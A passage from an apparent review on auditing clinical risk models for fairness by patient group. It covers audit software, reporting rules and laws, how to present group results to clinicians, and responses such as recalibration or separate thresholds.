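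The team presented the results to the people who would decide about the models and collected ten survey responses. In all ten, respondents said that performance figures by group would affect their decision, and in nine they said the same about calibration by group. This is weak evidence that the results would influence decisions, because the respondents were also the paper's authors and one of them answered twice, for two settings. When asked what else they wanted, respondents mentioned more reliable data on race in two of the responses.

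### What software does and what it leaves open

Several free tools now do the calculations that took Lu and colleagues much of their time. *FAIRMETRICS* (Smith, Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) describes one of them, the R package fairmetrics. A user supplies scores, outcomes and one attribute and gets a table of gaps and ratios with bootstrap intervals. The package handles two groups and one threshold at a time.

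The package's demonstration uses a model that predicts death within 28 days among intensive-care patients, with a decision threshold of 41%. The model missed 38% of deaths among women and 62% among men, a gap of 24 points with an interval from 9 to 39. Accuracy was 87% for women and 88% for men. Both results appear in the same table, and a user who reads the accuracy row first could conclude that the model is fair. The measures Matos and colleagues advise against include accuracy and another that the package reports, the ratio of missed cases to false alarms.

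seeBias, another R package, comes closer to the core set. It handles several groups, including intersectional ones, and draws error rates, ROC curves and calibration curves for each. Ning, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *seeBias*, tested it on a score that predicts whether the heart will restart after a cardiac arrest outside hospital. Sensitivity and false positive rate differed little by race among 11,730 test patients, but positive predictive value was notably lower for Black patients. The package also converts positive predictive value into the number of flags needed to find one true case, and leaves experts to judge whether a difference matters.

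Its plots mark a band from 0.8 to 1.25 times the reference group's value, borrowed from the "four-fifths rule" in US employment law. Ning and colleagues call the band a general reference, not proof of a disparity. Caution is justified because the result can depend on whether the audit compares cases caught or cases missed. If a model catches 95% of cases in one group and 77% in another, the ratio is 0.81, which is inside the band. The same model misses 5% of cases in the first group and 23% in the second, and that ratio is 4.6, far outside the band.

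EquiLense, from Stanford, adds a comparison of individual patients. Xu, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Group and Individual Fairness Auditing in Clinical AI*, match patients from different groups whose recorded clinical features are nearly identical and average the absolute difference between their scores. In a model that predicts delirium after surgery, Asian patients had the largest disparity when matched with White patients, at 0.045. Because the method ignores the sign of each difference, 0.045 doesn't show whether Asian patients' scores were too high or too low.

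The result also depends on which patients count as similar, and Xu and colleagues note that there is no consensus. Their narrower definition used only age, body mass index and a count of other illnesses. Two patients could match on all three even if one had a hand operation and the other a heart bypass, and a good model should give them different scores. The software sensibly lets the user choose the definition, but the user must then justify the choice.

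These tools can't determine whether the recorded outcome is the right one, which thresholds clinicians would accept, or which groups to examine. The published descriptions of fairmetrics and seeBias don't list net benefit as an output, so a hospital would need other software for its decision curves.

### What guidelines and laws require

By 2022, Lu and colleagues had counted at least 15 guidelines for reporting on models. The main guideline for prediction models is TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024. It calls for performance figures with confidence intervals, including for key patient groups, and a description of any steps taken to make the model fair. The STANDING Together consensus recommendations, which like TRIPOD+AI are not legally binding, cover who is in a dataset, who is missing, and whether performance differs between the groups concerned.

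In the United States, the Section 1557 rule requires health care providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use attributes such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The rule doesn't specify which fairness measure to use or how large a difference between groups is acceptable. A search based on inputs also wouldn't identify a racial gap in a tool that doesn't use race, such as the cost-prediction system.

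The rule's core protections remain in effect, but the government plans to narrow other requirements, such as those for model cards. In response, *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) addresses health system leaders, who decide what to buy. It offers them an equity checklist to use before a purchase, sample contract clauses, and a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that serve mainly poor patients.

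The European Union's AI Act treats most AI that needs outside certification as a medical device as high-risk. Developers must examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and must state in the instructions, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups. The Act doesn't define an acceptable gap between groups. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, so a buyer needs to check which date applies to a product.

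A contract can secure things these rules don't mention. For example, the Stanford team could have compared the two models fairly if it had been able to retrieve the score Epic's model gave each patient on the day the clinician answered.

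## Presenting results by group so that clinicians can act on them

Doctors treating individual patients have to decide whether to believe an alert, and whether to be reassured when there isn't one. The managers and senior clinicians who run the service have to decide whether to change the threshold or the model. Neither group can get its answer directly from an audit that only lists AUROCs and calibration slopes.

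### One page for the worked example

The clinic in the worked example acts on scores of 10% or more, and its clinicians consider thresholds from 5% to 20% reasonable. The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients in each group at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20%. "Flagged needlessly" means flagged without having the outcome. Brackets show 95% Wilson confidence intervals.

| Threshold | Group | Patients with the outcome | Flagged | Flagged needlessly | Missed |
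|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A | 100 | 540 | 450 (421–479) | 10 (6–17) |
| 5% | B | 100 | 250 | 180 (158–205) | 30 (22–40) |
| 10% (in use) | A | 100 | 250 | 180 (158–205) | 30 (22–40) |
| 10% (in use) | B | 100 | 85 | 45 (34–60) | 60 (50–69) |
| 20% | A | 100 | 85 | 45 (34–60) | 60 (50–69) |
| 20% | B | 100 | 0 | 0 (0–4) | 100 (96–100) |

At the current 10% threshold, the model misses 60 patients in group B and 30 in group A. The row for group B at 5% is identical to the row for group A at 10%, so a reader can see without any statistics that lowering group B's threshold to 5% would give it the same results that group A has now.

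The counts need to appear with the number of patients who have the outcome. The model has the same sensitivity in groups A and C, but it would miss 30 patients per 1,000 in group A and 15 in group C. Readers could think it works twice as well in group C unless they also see that 100 patients per 1,000 have the outcome in group A and only 50 in group C.

Managers also have to provide staff to respond to alerts. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* offers a useful format, a table of true and false alerts per day at each threshold for a model that predicts death in hospital. With 100 admissions a day, a 10% threshold produced 4.8 alerts a day, of which 1.1 were correct. A 5% threshold produced 9.1, of which 1.4 were correct. Lowering the threshold would catch about one more death every three days and add four false alerts every day. The table doesn't separate these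 counts by patient group, although the model's sensitivity and positive predictive value varied by age, race and sex.

The doctor with one patient needs much less:

| At the 10% threshold | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 28 in 100 have the outcome | 47 in 100 have the outcome |
| No alert | 4 in 100 have the outcome | 7 in 100 have the outcome |

An alert is more reliable in group B than in group A, but the absence of an alert is less reliable. The average risk of 7 in 100 among unflagged patients in group B understates the risk for some of them, because it combines 750 people at low risk with 165 who score 7% but have a real risk of 18%. The most useful line on the screen would be an instruction for those 165: "Group B, score between 5% and 10%: about 18 in 100 have the outcome. Assess as if flagged."

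That line has to appear next to the score. In *Performance and usability testing of an automated tool*, 12 clinicians tried two dashboards that showed a patient's risk of peripheral artery disease. Six had trouble interpreting the prediction, seven wanted the prediction inside the health record, and eight wanted fewer clicks.

Clinicians use performance figures when they have them, though not always the right ones. A doctor quoted in *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, a study of software that sorts chest X-rays, had learned at a briefing that the software's sensitivity was high and felt reassured whenever it reported an X-ray as normal. In the worked example, doctors given an overall sensitivity would feel as reassured about group B's patients as about group A's.

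### The same results as ratios and p values

Many audits would report the 10% threshold like this:

| Measure | Group B ÷ group A | p value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.57 | below 0.001 |
| False positive rate | 0.25 | below 0.001 |
| Positive predictive value | 1.68 | 0.001 |
| Negative predictive value | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy | 1.13 | below 0.001 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | not significant |

Readers will probably notice the 0.25 first because it is the ratio furthest from 1, but it reflects group B's fewer false alarms. The 60 missed patients lower both sensitivity and negative predictive value, but the sensitivity ratio looks alarming while the ratio for negative predictive value looks nearly equal. The p values don't help rank the problems, since almost all the differences are significant. A committee could reasonably conclude that the groups differ in several ways, some favouring B,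 and ask for further study. The table of counts leads to a more definite conclusion, that the model misses 30 more patients per 1,000 in group B than in group A and that a lower threshold for group B would find them.

Reporting counts matters more when samples are small. With a tenth as many patients, the ratios would stay the same but the sensitivity gap would no longer be statistically significant, and many readers would take that to mean there is no gap. Counts would show that the model missed 3 of 10 cases in group A (interval 11% to 60%) and 6 of 10 in group B (31% to 83%), so readers could see that it may be failing group B but that there are too few cases to be sure.

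### Evidence on counts and percentages

Doctors find it hard to work out from a test's sensitivity what a positive result means. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight questions. For each one, participants saw a test's sensitivity and specificity and the disease's prevalence as percentages, and had to give the probability that a patient with a positive result was ill. Depending on the question, 65% to 93% of participants were wrong. The physicians' scores, which took account of confidence in each answer, were not significantly better than the students'. Both groups' average scores were below zero, so confident wrong answers outweighed confident right ones.

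Natural frequencies, which are counts of people that keep the prevalence visible, make it easier to work out how likely someone with a positive result is to have the disease. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* uses mammography as its example. Of 1,000 women, 10 have breast cancer, and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 also test positive. So 9 of the 98 women with a positive result have cancer, or about 9%.

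The most quoted result in this field comes from *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, which reports that correct answers among 160 gynaecologists rose from 21% with probabilities to 87% with natural frequencies. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, the gynaecologists reached 87% after being trained to translate probabilities into natural frequencies, so the format alone can't explain the whole improvement. In an earlier experiment with students, natural frequencies alone raised correct answers only to almost half. The benefit of natural frequencies is still well supported, since a Cochrane review also found that health professionals and the public understood them better than probabilities.

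All of these studies asked people about one test in one population. Reading a table of results by group is harder, because the reader must compare several sets of counts and then decide whether to act.

### Model cards, dashboards and plots

Model cards often include performance by group. In interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one participant compared a standard card to the summary of an academic paper, and another wondered how many people would read it all before using the model at work. A third said they might not pay much attention to the size of a subgroup. In 2020, researchers at Duke University proposed a shorter version for clinicians, the "Model Facts" label. It fits on one page, like a medicine label, and covers the model's purpose, performance, directions for use and warnings.

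Even a good label may reach clinicians after they have started relying on the model. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) found that clinicians tended to follow a model's estimates before receiving any information about its training or validation.

People also overrate how well they understand such displays. In a survey of patients, *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, 87% rated labels for medical AI easy to read and 84% easy to understand, but these were their own ratings. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested understanding directly in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*. In their study, 35 human resources staff and 35 job seekers used a dashboard called FairAware to examine a job-matching algorithm with biases built into its data. The dashboard showed four fairness measures for each group and a weighted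 overall score.

Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named a worst-off group, 14 were wrong, and 14 gave unclear answers, typically naming an attribute, such as gender, instead of a group. The median score on a test of how the measures worked was 40% before the tasks and 43% after. Participants' belief that they understood the dashboard correlated more strongly with their familiarity with fairness measures (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26). Only the time they spent predicted whether they found the worst-off group.

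The dashboard displays the worst group, so finding it is easy. An audit committee also has to choose a response, and Verheyden and colleagues warn that this choice may depend more on real understanding of the results. They suggest building short questions into the tool, such as whether the score would rise or fall if one group's results got worse. The committee could do this without software by asking each member to say, from the printed page, how many patients in group B the model misses.

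People in the pilot overlooked warnings about group size, so the final version replaced the results for small groups with "not enough data". This keeps readers from reading too much into those results, but it also hides them. A plain fraction such as 2 of 5 would keep them visible.

Dashboards for technical staff let the user choose the measures. *FairVis* (2019) draws a line for each measure and marks each group on it, so an outlying group stands out. This is good for exploring, but it also lets users remove a measure that makes the model look unfair.

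The plots in seeBias come closer to what a clinician needs. Besides error rates and calibration curves for each group, Ning and colleagues draw box plots of the scores of patients with and without the outcome. They also plot, across thresholds, the number of alerts for each correct alert and the number of patients without an alert for each one who does not have the outcome (1 ÷ negative predictive value).

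In the worked example, staff work through 3.6 alerts for each true one in group A and 2.1 in group B, so B looks better served. Among patients without an alert, there are 1.04 for each one who is truly healthy in group A and 1.07 in group B. The 60 missed patients account for that difference, small as it looks. This ratio is close to 1 whenever most patients are healthy, so a count of missed cases is much clearer.

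### What happens when people learn that a model is biased

No published experiment seems to have shown clinicians a model's results by group and measured how their decisions changed, though some research comes close. The display in this section is therefore a reasoned but untested proposal.

*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) gave survey participants a medical model's accuracy by race and asked how fair the model was, so they were judging the model and not a patient. *Disparate Impact Diminishes Consumer Trust Even for Advantaged Users* (2021) told people that a bank's digital adviser helped customers on average, then showed them its results for men and women. Unequal results reduced trust even among people of the sex that gained more.

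*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports a study in which lay people predicted whether loan applicants would repay late, with help from a biased model. Telling them about the bias led some to correct for it, but others kept following the model. One reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to."

Clinicians who are not warned that a model is biased often fail to notice. A 2023 experiment gave 457 hospital clinicians real cases of respiratory failure. Their diagnostic accuracy was 73% without AI, and a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points, according to e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. When the model also explained its predictions, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI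 could be systematically biased by patient demographics, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports.

More explanation can make people more likely to follow an unfair model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), people who received the most explanatory material followed such a model in 89% of its errors, compared with 75% for the other participants. The two conditions with the most material also had the highest shares of people who rated the model fair. The participants weren't clinicians, but these results are a good reason to keep the display to one page.

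The wording of the advice matters too. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased model recommended an action, both clinicians and non-experts sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men. When the same model only flagged a description of the situation, their decisions did not change. This favours showing clinicians a risk and letting them choose the action, at least where they judge well unaided, since a flag that doesn't change decisions can't improve them either.

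### Warning labels

In the worked example, a general warning such as "This model is less accurate in group B" would make doctors doubt the more reliable alerts, because alerts are right more often in group B than in group A. If doctors dismissed a quarter of group B's alerts at random, the total number of missed cases would rise from 60 to 70.

This is a realistic worry. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found that clinicians accepted wrong advice in some studies and dismissed alerts in others. In some studies, trust collapsed after people saw the model make errors, even though it was performing within the expected range. A warning therefore has to make clear when to trust the model and when to be careful, as the bedside table does by advising clinicians to trust an alert and be careful when there is none.

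Warnings also change who is responsible. Roller and colleagues want every medical model to come with something like a medicine's package insert that reports performance by group, so that doctors know when to override the model. They argue that a biased model with clear warnings may still help, especially where no other decision support exists, but that transparency must not replace fairness. *Just data?* doubts that a warning is enough, because doctors would find it difficult to know how far to discount a biased result, and some patients would gain nothing from the discounting. For example, if software that catches overlooked skin cancers works poorly on dark skin and misses a patient's cancer, the doctor has no alert to reinterpret.

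Group B's patients are in the same position. With a label, each doctor has to remember, for each patient, that a 7% score really means 18%. The hospital could make that correction once, in the software. If it chooses the label, it shifts the job of correcting a known error from the people who can fix it to doctors who may forget on a busy day and may then get the blame. A label is easier to defend as a temporary measure, with a repair date and a named person responsible, or in a case like group D, whose scores are already correct.

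### Responses to a gap

Pfohl and colleagues advise auditing a clinical model for fairness only if people can interpret the results in light of the care that the model triggers. The same goes for choosing a response. The table compares several for the worked example, per 1,000 patients in each group:

| Response | Missed in A | Missed in B | Flagged needlessly in A | Flagged needlessly in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
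| Keep 10% for everyone | 30 | 60 | 180 | 45 |
| Lower the threshold to 5% for everyone | 10 | 30 | 450 | 180 |
| Recalibrate B's scores and keep 10% | 30 | 30 | 180 | 180 |
| Use 5% for B and 10% for A | 30 | 30 | 180 | 180 |
| Stop using the model in B | 30 | 100, minus those doctors find unaided | 180 | 0 |
| Have staff check B's patients who score 5% to 10% | 30 | 30 to 60 | 180 | 45 to 180 |

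#### Changing the shared threshold

Lowering the threshold for everyone doesn't require knowing a patient's group, but it makes group A worse off. To find 20 more cases in group A, the clinic would needlessly flag 270 more patients, or 13.5 per case. Its 10% threshold implies that it would accept at most nine. Group A's net benefit would fall from 50 to 40, while group B's would rise from 35 to 50. This response fits best when the original threshold was too high for everyone.

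Lotfinia and colleagues say future work on their chest radiograph models should check whether separate thresholds for each group remove the gaps between them without harming anyone.

#### Recalibrating

Multiplying the odds of group B's scores by 3.2 corrects all three rows of the display, while a 5% threshold for group B matches only one of them. The corrected scores will still work if clinicians later move to a 20% threshold. The statin studies also support this approach, since correcting for miscalibration benefited patients more than training models to have equal error rates.

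The correction is less reliable when it is estimated from fewer cases. With 100 cases, the 95% interval for the factor of 3.2 runs from about 2.6 to 4.0, and the clinic would flag the right patients with any factor in that range. With 10 cases, the interval runs from about 1.6 to 6.6. A factor of 6.6 would raise group B's 2% scores to 12%, and the clinic would flag another 290 patients whose real risk is about 7%.

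#### Retraining

Group D needs a model with better information, because no threshold or recalibration can separate patients whom the model cannot tell apart. Chest radiograph models seem to have this problem with age. Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients within hospitals and found significant age gaps in AUROC in 64 of their 117 models.

Training a model on more balanced data may not make it fairer. When Lotfinia and colleagues trained encoders on equal numbers of images from each race category, the typical race gap in false positive rates was 9.6 points, compared with 9.2 points for the publicly available encoders. They also cite work by Yang and colleagues, in which models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new data.

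In dermatology, Daneshjou and Ghassemi (2025) tested a diagnostic aid with 153 primary care physicians and 623 lay people. The aid, which performed evenly across skin tones, improved accuracy and reduced disparities in their diagnoses. Evidence of how people use a fairer model, rather than how the model performs, is rare.

Developers revised UTICalc, a urinary tract infection calculator already in clinical use, to make it fairer across racial groups, and its sensitivity became more equal between them. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, argue that more equal sensitivity isn't enough to show that patients are better off. They built a decision tree that follows patients through testing and treatment and puts a value on each outcome.

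#### Restricting use

Withdrawing the model from group B would remove the gap in its behaviour, but also the 40 correct alerts that the group gets now. Doctors would have to notice those patients without the model's help.

Doctors may not do as well as they did before the model existed. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, randomized 259 clinicians to see either all of a model's predictions or only those that were probably right. The cases were 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination. Where the software withheld a prediction, the screen said that the model "defers to you". These are the results for the predictions it identified as potentially harmful:

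| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Participants had to confirm they understood that a withheld prediction meant neither "yes" nor "no", but many seem to have read it as a "no". Compared with no AI, the miss rate was 13 points higher among clinicians who had never used decision support and only 2 points higher among those who had, although the study was too small to test that difference. The clinicians still saw the model's other predictions for the same patient, so withholding all predictions for one patient group might do less harm.

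Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) report more optimistic results in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*. They used emergency department records from two hospitals and a second model that hid predictions likely to be wrong. When the original model was better than the clinicians, this combination beat the clinicians alone and did not make the results less fair. But the clinicians' responses were simulated on the assumption that a clinician who sees no prediction decides as if there were no model, which Jabbour and colleagues found to be wrong.

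#### Adding a second check

In the last row of the table, a nurse or doctor checks group B's 165 patients with scores of 7%, 30 of whom have the outcome. That is one patient with the outcome for every five or six checked, a good yield if staff have the time. How many of the 30 they find depends on the quality of the check.

*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* proposes the reverse arrangement, in which the software checks the clinician. The doctor makes a diagnosis first, and the software raises a flag only if that diagnosis isn't on its own list of plausible ones. The flag can prompt a second opinion from a senior colleague. This avoids steering the doctor's first judgement, but it would not help group B if the software had the same weakness, as with the skin cancer safeguard.

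### Should groups have different thresholds?

Using a 5% threshold for group B is the quickest fix in the table, but also the most contested. Critics object that two patients with the same score of 7% would get different care because one of them belongs to group B.

Although the two patients have the same score, the group A patient's risk is 7% and the group B patient's is 18%. Separate thresholds treat patients at equal risk the same way, which a shared threshold fails to do because it compares only their scores.

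This reply doesn't work for group D, whose scores are well calibrated. At 10%, the model catches 58 of D's 100 cases, compared with 70 in group A. If the clinic lowered D's threshold to 5% to close that gap, the model would catch 96, but the number of patients flagged needlessly would rise from 207 to 720, and D's net benefit would fall from 35 to 16. Patients in D with a 7% risk would get the intervention, while patients in A with the same risk would not. The first question about a proposal for separate thresholds is therefore whether the group's scores are miscalibrated. If they aren't, a supporter needs another reason, such as a treatment that works better in one group or a decision to give worse-off patients priority for scarce places.

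Medicine has precedents for and against treating groups differently. Doctors diagnose anaemia below a haemoglobin of 13 grams per decilitre in men and 12 in women, and few people object. US laboratories, however, dropped a race adjustment from the standard kidney function equation after a 2021 recommendation, because it made Black patients' kidneys look healthier and could delay their referral for a transplant. That adjustment was also meant to improve accuracy. A threshold that helps a group today could harm it after the model or the patients change, unless someone keeps checking its effects.

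Using separate thresholds also requires knowing which group each patient belongs to. Records of race are often wrong or missing, and some patients belong to more than one group. Models may already perform worst for patients with incomplete records. Roller and colleagues' emergency triage model caught 86% of the most urgent cases overall but 67% among patients with no recorded age, and a rule based on age bands could not assign those patients a threshold.

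The law on race-specific thresholds is unsettled. Such a threshold makes race part of the decision even if race is not an input to the model, which could count as discrimination under the US Section 1557 rule. In 2023 the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions, partly under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which also applies to hospitals that take federal money. That case was not about medicine, and a hospital could argue that its thresholds correct a measurement error rather than favor a group. But doing nothing is also risky, because a hospital would find it hard to defend an alert as neutral if an audit showed that it missed twice as many patients in one group. The European Union's AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions, but doesn't address whether a hospital may set thresholds by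 ethnicity.

Recalibrating by group doesn't avoid any of this. Raising group B's 7% scores to about 20% and keeping a 10% threshold flags the same people as lowering the threshold for that group, and it uses the same information about them. Staff and patients can see a separate threshold but not a recalibration built into the score. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues recommend that developers check whether using protected attributes as predictors, where feasible, narrows health inequalities, which at least makes the choice explicit.

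The best solution is one that doesn't need the group label. If group B's scores are low because doctors recorded its earlier illnesses less often, a blood test or another measurement that doesn't depend on those records might correct the scores for everyone with incomplete records, whatever their group. That takes longer than changing a threshold, and group B's patients would keep missing alerts in the meantime.
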